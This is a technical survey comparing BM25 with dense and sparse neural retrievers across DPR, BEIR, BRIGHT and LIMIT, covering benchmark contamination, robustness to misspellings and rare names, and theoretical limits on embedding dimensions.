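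String matching can also miss good passages, for instance when the text has "7" and the expected answer is "seven". The scores are therefore not strict upper limits on how often a retriever finds evidence.

### What later comparisons found

Both the DPR paper and its replication tested a model from 2020. Abdallah and colleagues compared BM25 with several newer retrievers on the same Wikipedia passages:

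| Retriever | Natural Questions, top 1 | Top 20 | Top 100 | TriviaQA, top 1 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 23.5 | 64.9 | 79.7 | 48.2 | 77.3 | 83.9 |
| DPR | 44.6 | 79.5 | 86.8 | 57.5 | 79.8 | 85.1 |
| ANCE | 50.8 | 82.5 | 88.3 | 56.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| ColBERT | 43.0 | 82.1 | 88.6 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| BGE | 48.0 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 57.8 | 82.9 | 86.9 |

The retrievers had different training data, so not every score is strictly in-domain. Even so, BGE's top-20 lead over BM25 is still much larger on Natural Questions (17.8 points) than on TriviaQA (5.6 points).

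The gap also shrinks as the reader receives more passages. On Natural Questions, DPR leads BM25 by 21 points when the reader gets one passage and by 7 when it gets 100. BM25 needs its top 100 passages to match DPR's top 20. A system with room for only a few passages in its prompt therefore gains most from the dense retriever.

Better training has widened the gap again. Pradeep and colleagues tested DPR-DKRR, a version of DPR trained to favour the passages that a reader model relied on most. Its top-20 accuracy was 84.3% on Natural Questions, 20 points above BM25, and 83.7% on TriviaQA, 7 points above. On MS MARCO, the best dense retrievers score about twice as high as BM25 in MRR@10.

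However, these comparisons are between a trained retriever and an untrained one. Pradeep and colleagues also tested generation-augmented retrieval, which adds a trained model to BM25. They trained T5, a language model from Google, on questions from each dataset. For a new question, T5 generates a possible answer, a sentence that might contain the answer, and the titles of likely articles. BM25 then searches three times, each time with the question plus one of these kinds of text, and reciprocal rank fusion merges the results.

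| Method, top-20 accuracy | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64.0 | 76.4 |
| BM25 with T5's guesses | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| DPR | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| DPR-DKRR | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| DPR-DKRR and BM25 with T5's guesses | 84.9 | 85.0 |

With the guesses, BM25 closed about four fifths of its gap to the original DPR on Natural Questions and moved ahead of it on TriviaQA. Much of DPR's advantage may therefore come from learning what the dataset's questions and answers are like, rather than from dense vectors themselves. But this method loses BM25's main practical advantages, because it needs labelled questions and runs a three-billion-parameter model for every query. Fusion improved DPR-DKRR by only 0.6 points on Natural Questions and 1.3 on TriviaQA.

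About a third of the test questions in both datasets closely paraphrase a training question, according to an earlier analysis cited by Pradeep and colleagues. A trained model could do well on these by remembering the answer. On such questions from Natural Questions, DPR-DKRR had a top-100 accuracy of 95.1%, slightly below the 96.3% for BM25 with T5's guesses. On questions where neither the wording nor the answer had appeared in training, DPR-DKRR scored 81.0% and BM25 with T5's guesses scored 77.6%. Repeated questions therefore don't explain the dense retriever's lead over the other trained method, although its lead on new questions was only 12 questions out of 357. Pradeep and colleagues did not report plain BM25's scores for these groups, so it is unclear how much of the original gap depended on repetition.

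## Whether the advantage survives on unfamiliar documents

DPR led on questions much like those it was trained on, but retrievers often have to search documents unlike their training data. In 2021, most dense retrievers did worse than BM25 on such documents. By 2026, most dense retrievers did better than BM25, although some may have been trained on the datasets used to test them.

### What BEIR found in 2021

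Most earlier studies had trained and tested a retriever on the same dataset. Thakur and colleagues built BEIR to measure how well retrievers perform when the data change. They ran ten retrieval systems, most trained on MS MARCO, on 18 other datasets. The average query is three words long in one medical collection and 193 in ArguAna, where each query is a complete argument. The documents range from tweets to news articles, and datasets from different subject areas share little vocabulary.

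| System | MS MARCO, nDCG@10 | BEIR average relative to BM25 | BEIR datasets where it beat BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – | – |
| DPR | 0.177 | −47.7% | 1 of 18 |
| ANCE | 0.388 | −7.4% | 4 of 18 |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% | 8 of 18 |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% | 9 of 18 |
| BM25 with a reranker | 0.413 | +11% | 16 of 18 |

TAS-B scored 79% higher than BM25 on MS MARCO but lower on ten of the 18 other datasets. DPR outscored BM25 only on Natural Questions, which was part of its training data.

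The sparse retriever SPARTA, which uses BERT to weight terms, also did poorly on unfamiliar documents. It scored 0.351 on MS MARCO but averaged 20.3% below BM25 on BEIR. For both dense and sparse retrievers, a high score on familiar data was a poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

Thakur and colleagues also tried adapting TAS-B to each collection without human labels. A language model wrote five questions for each of up to 100,000 documents, and TAS-B trained further on these questions. This raised its score on TREC-COVID from 0.481 to 0.619 but lowered its score on Natural Questions from 0.463 to 0.358. Its average score was still 3.6% below BM25's.

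Some of BM25's wins may be partly due to biased labels. Filling in missing labels on TREC-COVID put ANCE clearly ahead of BM25, and other BEIR datasets have a similar bias. BioASQ's annotators judged documents that a term-matching search had found. For Signal-1M, a collection of tweets, seven of the eight methods used to find candidates relied on shared words.

### The same test with newer retrievers

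Velev and Spitz repeated the comparison in September 2026 with 33 retrievers on the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets. They also used LoTTE, a set of questions from StackExchange forums on less common subjects. LoTTE's measure, success@5, is the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top five.

| Retriever | BEIR, nDCG@10 | LoTTE, success@5 | MS MARCO, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
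| DPR | 0.251 | 0.279 | 0.106 |
| ANCE | 0.399 | 0.567 | 0.275 |
| BM25 | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.185 |
| TAS-B | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.340 |
| Contriever | 0.464 | 0.621 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.508 | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| GTE-large | 0.587 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.612 | 0.876 | 0.389 |

The older models did about as well on BEIR as they had in 2021. However, 19 of the 25 dense retrievers scored higher than BM25, five scored lower, and TAS-B tied. NV-Embed-v2 led BM25 by 18.5 points. Velev and Spitz count ColBERTv2 as a dense retriever.

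Larger models explain only part of this progress. Contriever uses a BERT-sized network but beats BM25, and GTE-large, another BERT-style model, scored higher than the much larger RepLLaMA (0.534). Retrievers can also improve on BM25 without dense vectors, since SPLADE-v3 is sparse and had the highest MS MARCO score of all 33 retrievers.

BM25's strong results in 2021 also depended partly on the choice of datasets. On LoTTE, ANCE and TAS-B both beat it by at least nine points, even though neither did so on BEIR.

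On suitable hardware, GTE-large is nearly as fast as BM25. NV-Embed-v2 scores 2.5 points higher than GTE-large on BEIR but takes about four times as long. SPLADE-v3 took 117 milliseconds per query on MS MARCO. On TREC-DL 2019, a small set of MS MARCO queries with fuller labels, SPLADE-v3 scored 0.725 at 126 milliseconds per query and NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.753 at 1,292. The 1,292-millisecond figure overstates the delay in a running system because it includes the time to load the index, averaged over only 43 queries.

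Velev and Spitz ran every model off the shelf, following its public documentation and tuning nothing for individual datasets. They ran BM25 at its default settings and gave one general prompt to models that take instructions. This is close to what an ordinary user would do, but it probably understates what some models can achieve. NV-Embed-v2 scored 2.7 points below its published BEIR result, and BGE scored 2.3 below. Of the 109 scores with published counterparts, 76 were within two standard errors of them.

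### How the lead varies with the task and the collection

Li and colleagues tested nine retrievers on 30 datasets from MS MARCO, BEIR and two harder benchmarks, BRIGHT and BrowseComp-Plus. Simple averages across these datasets can mislead because some are much harder than others and their sizes vary widely. Quora, for example, has 10,000 queries, while Touché-2020 has 49.

They therefore fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each dataset and query, which is possible because all nine retrievers were tested on the same ones. From this they calculated estimated marginal means, which are the nDCG@10 scores expected of a retriever on a certain kind of task or collection if the dataset were of average difficulty. For example, BM25 averages about 0.70 over the 11,397 queries on collections from online communities because most of those queries are Quora's easy duplicate questions,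 but its estimated marginal mean for those collections is 0.266.

The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest general-purpose models they tested.

| Grouping | Kind of task or collection | BM25 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Web passage retrieval | 0.221 | 0.442 |
| Task | Biomedical search | 0.475 | 0.617 |
| Task | Question answering | 0.328 | 0.560 |
| Task | Duplicate questions | 0.769 | 0.890 |
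| Task | Finding entities | 0.310 | 0.499 |
| Task | Predicting citations | 0.144 | 0.328 |
| Task | Fact checking | 0.434 | 0.743 |
| Task | Finding arguments | 0.261 | 0.625 |
| Task | Sources for StackExchange posts | 0.173 | 0.214 |
| Task | Code | 0.158 | 0.182 |
| Task | Theorems | 0.072 | 0.296 |
| Collection | General web | 0.107 | 0.320 |
| Collection | Wikipedia | 0.402 | 0.666 |
| Collection | Scientific papers | 0.441 | 0.603 |
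| Collection | Online communities | 0.266 | 0.398 |
| Collection | Specialised knowledge bases | 0.124 | 0.422 |

Qwen3 leads in every row, but by only two points on code and four on StackExchange posts.

The method corrects the general level of the scores for difficulty, but the estimated gap between two retrievers still comes mainly from the datasets with the most queries. Of the two argument datasets, Qwen3 scored higher on ArguAna (0.766 to 0.387) and BM25 scored higher on Touché-2020 (0.444 to 0.357). Qwen3's estimated lead on arguments is nevertheless 36 points, because ArguAna, with 1,406 queries, is much larger. BM25's estimate for finding arguments, 0.261, is lower than its actual score on either dataset.

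The raw scores support the same general conclusion without this complication. Qwen3 beat BM25 on 27 of the 30 datasets, tied on one, and lost on Touché-2020 and Pony. Pony concerns a little-used programming language, and both retrievers did badly on it. The BM25 baseline was rather weak, scoring 0.529 on TREC-COVID where Thakur and colleagues had measured 0.656, but Qwen3 scored well above both figures, at 0.947.

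One model, ReasonEmbed, failed almost completely on some kinds of query, according to Li and colleagues. It is a version of Qwen3 trained for questions that require reasoning, and it had the highest score on nine of BRIGHT's 12 datasets. Yet its estimated marginal mean was 0.002 for queries asking how to do something and 0.008 for those seeking advice, compared with 0.262 and 0.299 for BM25.

That description is probably too strong, because the estimates exaggerate how badly ReasonEmbed did. ReasonEmbed's estimate for online communities is 0.045, but it scored between 0.355 and 0.564 on all nine datasets in that group. The low estimate comes mostly from Quora, where ReasonEmbed scored 0.485 and BM25 scored 0.769. The method applies that deficit to harder datasets, where BM25 scores below 0.3. The estimates for how-to and advice queries probably have the same flaw.

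Scoring 28 points below BM25 at finding duplicate questions on Quora is a serious failure for an eight-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues suspect a mismatch with its training or its prompt but could not establish the cause. Two other reasoning models, ReasonIR and DIVER, scored 0.810 and 0.884 on Quora, so training for reasoning does not always hurt performance this much.

### When the winner changes with the document

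An average over many datasets may not predict the result on one organisation's files. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) compared BM25 with five small embedding models on four Indian government documents. A language model wrote 200 questions for each document and copied out the text that answered them. The main measure was the share of this text that appeared in the top ten retrieved passages.

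BM25 did better than dense retrieval on the civil service leave rules, which contain many numerical tables, and on the conduct rules, which consist largely of prohibitions and exceptions. Dense retrieval did better on a large compilation of service rules and on the Right to Information Act. All four documents are official rules in English, so the better retriever can differ even between documents with the same language and similar subjects.

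The choice of embedding model mattered as well. Singh tested 36 combinations of document, text-extraction method and passage-splitting method. E5-base beat BM25 in 86% of them and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 36, while MPNet-base lost to BM25 in 72%. MPNet-base did especially badly on questions about the text around tables, finding 43% of the evidence in its top five passages, compared with at least 79% for the other retrievers.

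Most of these differences were small, and E5-base had a statistically significant win in only one of its 36 comparisons after correction for the number of tests. Some gaps were larger. With one set-up on the conduct rules, BM25 found 92% of the evidence and MPNet-base found 71%. With one set-up on the Right to Information Act, E5-base found 96% and BM25 found 87%.

Singh tested no large modern embedder, so the study does not show that BM25 would beat one on the leave rules. The language model was also given the source text when it wrote each question, as SQuAD's annotators were, and questions written this way tend to reuse the text's words. But the result fits the test on financial filings, where BM25 beat a commercial embedder from OpenAI.

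### Training data that overlaps with BEIR

BEIR remains a standard test, and *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) counts 156 models with complete results in MTEB's repository. The main objection to the newer BEIR scores is that the datasets may no longer be unfamiliar to the models. Seven of BEIR's 18 datasets come with their own training questions, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that researchers now routinely use them.

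This is not necessarily cheating, because according to *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), models mostly train on a dataset's training questions and not on its test labels. But for a model trained on FEVER's training questions, FEVER is an in-domain test, as Natural Questions was for DPR, so the score is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a law firm's files. *HAKARI-Bench* also warns that the huge web collections used in pretraining may contain test data, whatever developers disclose.

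Some of the models in the comparison of 33 retrievers have this problem. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) reports a heavy overlap between BEIR and the training data of BGE and GTE. GTE's training data include duplicate questions from StackExchange, which is what one BEIR dataset tests. Velev and Spitz used a version of RetroMAE that its developers had fine-tuned on BEIR datasets. GTE-large's 16-point lead over BM25 is therefore likely to be smaller on documents new to it.

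*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) proposes a simple measure of the problem, called the zero-shot score:

zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on / all benchmark datasets)

A model trained on five of 20 datasets would score 75%. The score depends on what developers disclose, and training on a dataset closely related to a test dataset doesn't lower it. MTEB's leaderboard at first showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. This hid strong models whose developers had been open about their data, while still showing some whose developers had disclosed nothing.

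Another approach is to delete test items that overlap with training data. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), which introduces one dense (single-vector) model and one late-interaction model, did this for BEIR using the two models' training data. It removed an item if that data contained an exact copy or at least half of the item's 13-word sequences. After the removal, nearly every dense model fell in the rankings, while every late-interaction model held its place or rose. This suggests that overlap inflates the scores of dense retrievers in particular. But the paper checked for overlap only with its own models' training data, so the result can't show how much of BEIR each of the other models had seen.

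Even a clean version of BEIR would be a limited test of retrieval. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) points out that several BEIR tasks, such as predicting citations, are not strictly retrieval.

### Private and newer tests

Private test data should solve the problem of overlap. RTEB, the retrieval leaderboard on which NVIDIA's models have ranked first, started in October 2025 with public datasets and 13 private ones. Only the maintainers of MTEB can run models on the private data, and they have promised not to publish models trained on it. A model that does much worse on the private datasets has probably overfitted to the public ones. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) reports that some models' scores dropped notably, but it doesn't name the models or give scores for BM25.

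Some of RTEB's private datasets reuse public material. One comes from TAT-QA, a set of financial questions, and another includes data from FiQA, which is part of BEIR. About half of all RTEB datasets began as question-answering sets, and Hugging Face acknowledges that this may favour keyword matching.

MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page states that the column for private datasets has been temporarily removed, and after a change to MTEB's code, the ranking uses only public datasets. First place on RTEB is therefore not evidence of good results on private datasets.

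Some evidence suggests that progress on BEIR carries over to other tests. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* describes using language models to find training passages wrongly labelled as irrelevant. Correcting those labels raised two dense retrievers' scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and by 1.7 to 1.8 points on AIR-Bench, which served as an out-of-domain check. If the correction had only fitted the models more closely to BEIR, their AIR-Bench scores should have risen less than their BEIR scores.

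Another check is to test retrievers on a benchmark released after them. BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 hard research questions and a collection of whole web pages, appeared after the three general-purpose language-model retrievers that Li and colleagues tested. Qwen3 scored 0.201 at finding pages with evidence, and BM25 scored 0.044. However, BM25 ran at the default settings, which had worked badly on whole web pages in Meng and colleagues' tests. In those tests, agents searching with keywords did better with BM25 than with a Qwen3 embedder once the pages were split into passages. So even on new material, which retriever does better can depend on how the query is worded and how long the indexed texts are.

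### Questions that need reasoning

BRIGHT tests a different kind of unfamiliarity, in which the relevant document often shares few words with the query and may not be on an obviously similar subject. Its 1,384 queries include long forum posts, programming problems and mathematical questions. For a mathematical question, the relevant document might be the theorem needed to solve it.

Li and colleagues' average scores show how much harder this is than BEIR:

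| Retriever | Kind | BEIR, nDCG@10 | BRIGHT, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Lexical | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| Contriever | BERT-style dense | 0.473 | 0.150 |
| BGE-M3 | BERT-style dense | 0.503 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3 | General language-model dense | 0.649 | 0.227 |
| Linq | General language-model dense | 0.622 | 0.242 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | General language-model dense | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| ReasonIR | Reasoning dense | 0.527 | 0.243 |
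| DIVER | Reasoning dense | 0.535 | 0.290 |
| ReasonEmbed | Reasoning dense | 0.483 | 0.379 |

On these questions, BM25 scores about the same as the BERT-style retrievers. The general-purpose models beat it by 8 to 10 points, and ReasonEmbed beats it by 23. On BEIR, ReasonEmbed's lead over BM25 shrinks to 6 points, and it falls well behind the general-purpose models. Li and colleagues call this a "specialization tax". A developer who expects both kinds of question would have to accept weaker results on one kind or run two retrievers.

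Overlap with training data may affect BRIGHT too. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) describes removing 133 possible matches with BRIGHT from ReasonRank, a set of 6,721 training records for reasoning tasks. If each matched a different query, they would cover nearly a tenth of the benchmark. Perfect scores on those queries would raise the average score by less than 10 points, so an overlap of that size could not explain all of a 23-point lead.

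## Why each retriever misses what the other finds

There are several common explanations for why BM25 finds passages that dense retrievers miss, and vice versa. Some rest on controlled experiments, in which researchers changed only one thing, such as the wording of a document. Others are plausible accounts that people have fitted to benchmark scores.

### Different words for the same thing

BM25 can't match "feline" to "cat", so it should miss passages that answer a question using different words. Comparing datasets is a poor way to measure this effect, because a result such as BM25 outperforming dense retrievers on SQuAD could have several causes.

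In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested retrievers on two versions of a collection that differed only in wording. The collection had 46 short documents, each listing what one invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?", each with two relevant documents. For the second version, a language model replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while that of the dense retriever Qwen3 fell by 38.9%. BM25 was almost perfect on the original documents but did worse than most of the dense retrievers on the reworded ones.

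This is good evidence that mismatched words make BM25 fail, but the size of the drop is specific to this test. Each query named only one item, so replacing that item usually left BM25 with nothing useful to match, whereas a longer question normally shares at least a few words with its answer. The replacements were also imperfect, since some were scientific names or broader terms and others kept a shared word, as when "scuba diving" became "underwater diving".

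### Misspelled and reworded questions

Dense retrievers also lose accuracy when the words change. Li and colleagues altered the questions in four datasets and recorded how far nDCG@10 fell, as a percentage of the original score. These are the results for MS MARCO:

| Change to the question | Fall in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| One word misspelled | 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and GTE, about 17% for BGE-M3, 27% for DIVER and ReasonEmbed, 42% for Contriever |
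| One word replaced with a synonym | 22–27% |
| Whole question paraphrased | 13–20% |
| Common words removed | 3–10% |

Misspellings harmed the newer general-purpose models much less than they harmed Contriever, perhaps because the newer models' training text contained more typing errors. Synonyms harmed every model, but poor substitutions probably account for part of that fall. The software chose synonyms without checking the grammar, and in a question about the release of an iPhone it changed "come out" to "arriving out".

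Short questions are also more sensitive to rewording. MS MARCO's queries average six words, so changing one word alters a large part of the question. On HotpotQA, where questions average 17.6 words, paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3%.

Li and colleagues left BM25 out of this test, partly because another part of their study used attacks that work only on trained models. Some of the missing results follow from the BM25 formula. Swapping two words has no effect on BM25, which ignores word order, but in the experiment it lowered Contriever's performance on Natural Questions by about 3% and that of several larger models by more. Removing common words has little effect on BM25 because it gives them low weights.

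Misspelling a rare word can seriously distort BM25's ranking. In the earlier repair-manual example, suppose the engineer types "E4172 pump" instead of "E4127 pump". Passage A, which contains the right code, falls from 12.20 points to 3.91 and ranks below passage B, which never mentions the code. Misspelling a common word would matter much less. The average loss depends on which words people misspell, so we can't tell from the formula whether BM25 would lose more than the 6–12% that the best dense models lose.

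### Rare names

A common criticism of dense retrievers is that they confuse unfamiliar names. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, using a dataset called EntityQuestions. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, into questions using 24 templates, such as "Where was [name] born?", with up to 1,000 questions per template. The table gives top-20 accuracy, as percentages, for BM25 and two versions of DPR.

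| Question | DPR (Natural Questions) | DPR (four datasets) | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3 | 78.9 | 90.6 |
| Where is the headquarter of [name]? | 70.0 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
| Who was [name] created by? | 54.1 | 57.7 | 72.6 |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6 | 48.1 | 89.7 |
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 41.8 | 75.3 |
| Average of all 24 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 72.0 |

DPR trained on Natural Questions trailed BM25 by 22 points, even though the test questions were much simpler than its training questions. The gap was especially large for questions about people.

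To test whether rarity was the cause, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted names into eight groups by the number of Wikipedia links to each. DPR did well on the most common names, but its accuracy fell quickly as names became rarer. BM25's accuracy depended much less on popularity. DPR also tended to do better on names that had appeared in its training questions than on names chosen at random.

They then trained DPR further on up to 8,000 examples of a single question type. No word from the training facts appeared in the test facts, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising the names.

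| Training | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions only | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Further training of both encoders | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Further training of the passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
| Further training of the question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25, for comparison | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

After training on the question type, DPR handled unseen names about as well as BM25. Training on a different wording, "What is the birthplace of [name]?", worked just as well. The usual explanation is therefore only partly correct. A dense vector can represent a rare name, but DPR's original training didn't produce vectors that keep the details needed to answer these questions.

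Most of the problem seems to come from the passage vectors, since retraining the question encoder alone helped far less with birthplace questions. A plot of the vectors supports this explanation. Before the extra training, passages that answered birthplace questions lay close together, which makes it hard for any question vector to pick out the right one. Afterwards, they were more spread out. The plot is weak evidence by itself because it reduces 768 dimensions to two, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion.

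Training DPR on birthplace questions lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. Training on both kinds of question kept that accuracy at 70.8% but left birthplace accuracy at only 52.0%. A more promising remedy was to train DPR on PAQ, a very large set of machine-generated questions, to expose the passage encoder to more varied text. Sciavolino and colleagues then kept the passage vectors fixed and trained a separate question encoder for each of the 24 question types. This reached an average accuracy of 68.4%, close to BM25's 72.0%, but a system would need to know which encoder to use for each question.

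Newer dense retrievers do better with names in general. In Li and colleagues' estimates of how well retrievers find entities, all eight dense retrievers scored higher than BM25, but the test did not separate common names from rare ones. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers still have blind spots for particular entities and that a small classifier can predict which ones. Neither result shows how far dense retrievers still trail BM25 on the rarest names.

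### How much one vector can represent

A more theoretical explanation is that a short vector has too little room to represent every combination of documents that a query might need. Weller and colleagues made this argument with a table that marks which documents are relevant to which queries. Here is a small version:

| Query | Ann's profile | Ben's profile | Cara's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
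| Who likes pears? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes plums? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If each vector is a single number, no retriever can answer all three queries. Suppose Ann's profile is at 1, Ben's at 2 and Cara's at 3. The score is the query's number times the document's, so a positive query ranks Cara and Ben highest and a negative one ranks Ann and Ben highest. No query can rank Ann and Cara as the top two, because Ben is always between them. Rearranging the profiles only changes which one is in the middle.

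Vectors of two numbers are enough for a query to rank any two of the three profiles above the third. If the profiles are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, a query at the point opposite Cara scores 0.5 with Ann, 0.5 with Ben and −1 with Cara. Queries opposite Ann and Ben work the same way for the other two pairs.

The sign-rank of a relevance table makes this idea precise. With every 0 in the table changed to −1, the sign-rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which some choice of query and document vectors produces scores with exactly those signs. For this table, it is 2. Weller and colleagues prove that ranking every relevant document above every irrelevant one takes either as many dimensions as the sign-rank or one fewer. A retriever with fewer dimensions than this ranking needs must get some query wrong, however well it is trained.

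The first version of their paper relied mainly on this argument, but the sign-rank is small in practice. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that if each query has k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. With two relevant documents per query, five dimensions are enough.

A construction for k = 2 shows how this is possible. Number the documents and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). For any two relevant documents a and b, some query vector gives document t the following score, apart from a constant that is the same for every document:

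score = −(t − a)² × (t − b)²

The score is 0 for documents a and b and negative for all others, so the right two always come first. With a fifth number, all the vectors can have the same length.

This construction is useless in a real system because it scores relevant documents too slightly above the others. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues calculated the guaranteed margin in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026). For 50,000 documents and k = 2, their formula gives less than 10⁻²⁰. A four-byte number holds about seven significant digits, so rounding errors would be larger than the margin.

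### Requiring a margin

Weller and colleagues' current version therefore requires the relevant documents to win by a clear margin. With all vectors scaled to length 1, let γ be half the smallest gap between a relevant document's score and an irrelevant one's. If every possible set of k documents must be retrievable, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets of k documents) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

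The proof is a packing argument. Queries for two different sets must be at least 2γ apart, since otherwise they would produce nearly the same scores. Only a limited number of points can be that far apart in d dimensions, so more sets require more dimensions.

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 12 dimensions when k = 2, 52 when k = 10, and 425 when k = 100. The first two are far below the 768 to 4,096 dimensions of the models in use. The minimum matters in practice only when queries have hundreds of relevant documents and users might want any combination of them.

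The figure of 425 dimensions for k = 100 also needs correcting, because it assumes a margin of 0.1. Bangachev and colleagues proved that the largest possible margin in a large collection is about 1 / (2√k), regardless of the number of dimensions. For k = 100, that is 0.05. With γ = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 335 dimensions.

Bangachev and colleagues also proved that a retriever can almost reach the greatest possible margin with a number of dimensions proportional to k × log n, where n is the number of documents. For a given k, each doubling of the collection therefore requires only a fixed number of extra dimensions. They offer this as a reason why DPR can search 21 million passages with only 768 numbers per vector.

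### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also tested capacity by experiment. They dropped the language model and let an optimiser adjust each query and document vector directly, using the correct answers. Real retrievers lack this advantage because they must compute their vectors from text. For each number of dimensions, the researchers added documents until the optimiser could no longer make every pair of documents retrievable.

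| Dimensions | Number of documents at which the optimiser failed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 32 | 296 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fitted to these results and extended to larger vectors predicts failure at about 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These are long extrapolations, since the largest vectors measured had 45 dimensions.

The limits in the table also depend partly on the training method, so they do not measure capacity alone. In theory, five dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the optimiser, which used the same kind of loss as DPR, failed at 14 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss and succeeded with far fewer dimensions.

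### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test real retrievers. It has 50,000 of the short profiles described earlier. Only 46 of the profiles are relevant to any of the queries, and the 1,000 queries cover almost every possible pair of those 46. The text is very simple, so the difficulty should come from the number of combinations.

| Retriever | Numbers per vector | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
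|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 85.7% | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1% | 34.6% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 | 4,096 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The last four are dense retrievers built on language models, and all of them failed badly. BM25 succeeded because the queries repeat the exact words of the profiles, so its score doesn't indicate how well it would handle ordinary questions. The late-interaction model, GTE-ModernColBERT, scored well above the single-vector models, but its score seems sensitive to the set-up. Another team later measured its recall@10 at 84.3%.

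Even the version with only 46 documents was difficult for dense retrievers. Promptriever had a recall@2 of 54.3% and Qwen3 had 19.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a text-generating model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 documents.

Weller and colleagues see the number of dimensions as a crucial factor, and scores generally rose with it. On the small version, Promptriever's recall@2 rose from 6.1% with 32 dimensions to 54.3% with 4,096. But they shortened the vectors by cutting off the end, which especially harms models not trained for it. The comparison between models suggests another cause, since Promptriever's recall was almost three times Qwen3's with vectors of the same length.

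### Whether dimension or training explains the failure

Weller and colleagues tested whether the models did badly because this kind of text was unfamiliar to them. They trained another embedding model on about 2,000 similar queries about different items, and its recall@10 reached only 2.8%. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall@10 was at least 98.4%, even with 32-dimensional vectors. They conclude that unfamiliar text was not the problem. The second result shows that 32 dimensions can represent nearly all the required combinations, so a lack of dimensions can't explain why models with 4,096 do so badly.

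In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested the two explanations more directly. They took a retriever's existing document vectors and used the correct answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On LIMIT, these query vectors achieved perfect recall with the document vectors of both Qwen3 and DistilBERT, a much smaller model, so neither model's document vectors ruled out a perfect result.

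They then kept the document vectors fixed and trained the query side on 700 of LIMIT's 1,000 queries. Qwen3 learned those queries perfectly, but its recall was only 6.8% on the other 300, even though their relevant documents came from the same group of 46. GTE-ModernColBERT scored 99.8% after similar training, probably because it compares individual words. On BRIGHT, Qwen3's average recall was 98.2% on the training queries and 24.5% on the rest.

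The perfect recall of the hand-fitted query vectors shows that 768 dimensions are enough to separate the documents, but it doesn't show that the document vectors contain the right information in a form that a query encoder could use. Random document vectors would pass the same test. In 768 dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to each other, so a query vector that is the sum of any two scores those two far above the other 49,998.

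The poor results on new queries also depend on the training set-up, as Wikum and colleagues acknowledge. The BRIGHT datasets provided only 53 to 135 training queries each, and keeping the document vectors fixed also hurt results in the experiments on rare names. But Weller and colleagues' model also failed on new queries, even though they had not restricted training to the query side. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the failure on LIMIT comes mainly from what the models learn.

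Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can exist but be impractical to learn. In their artificial task, the correct documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain hidden keywords. A small neural network could represent this rule, but any learner that sees only averages over the training data, as standard neural-network training roughly does, would need an exponential number of steps to do better than guessing. Relevance in ordinary search doesn't depend on such a rule, so the proof shows only that this barrier is possible.

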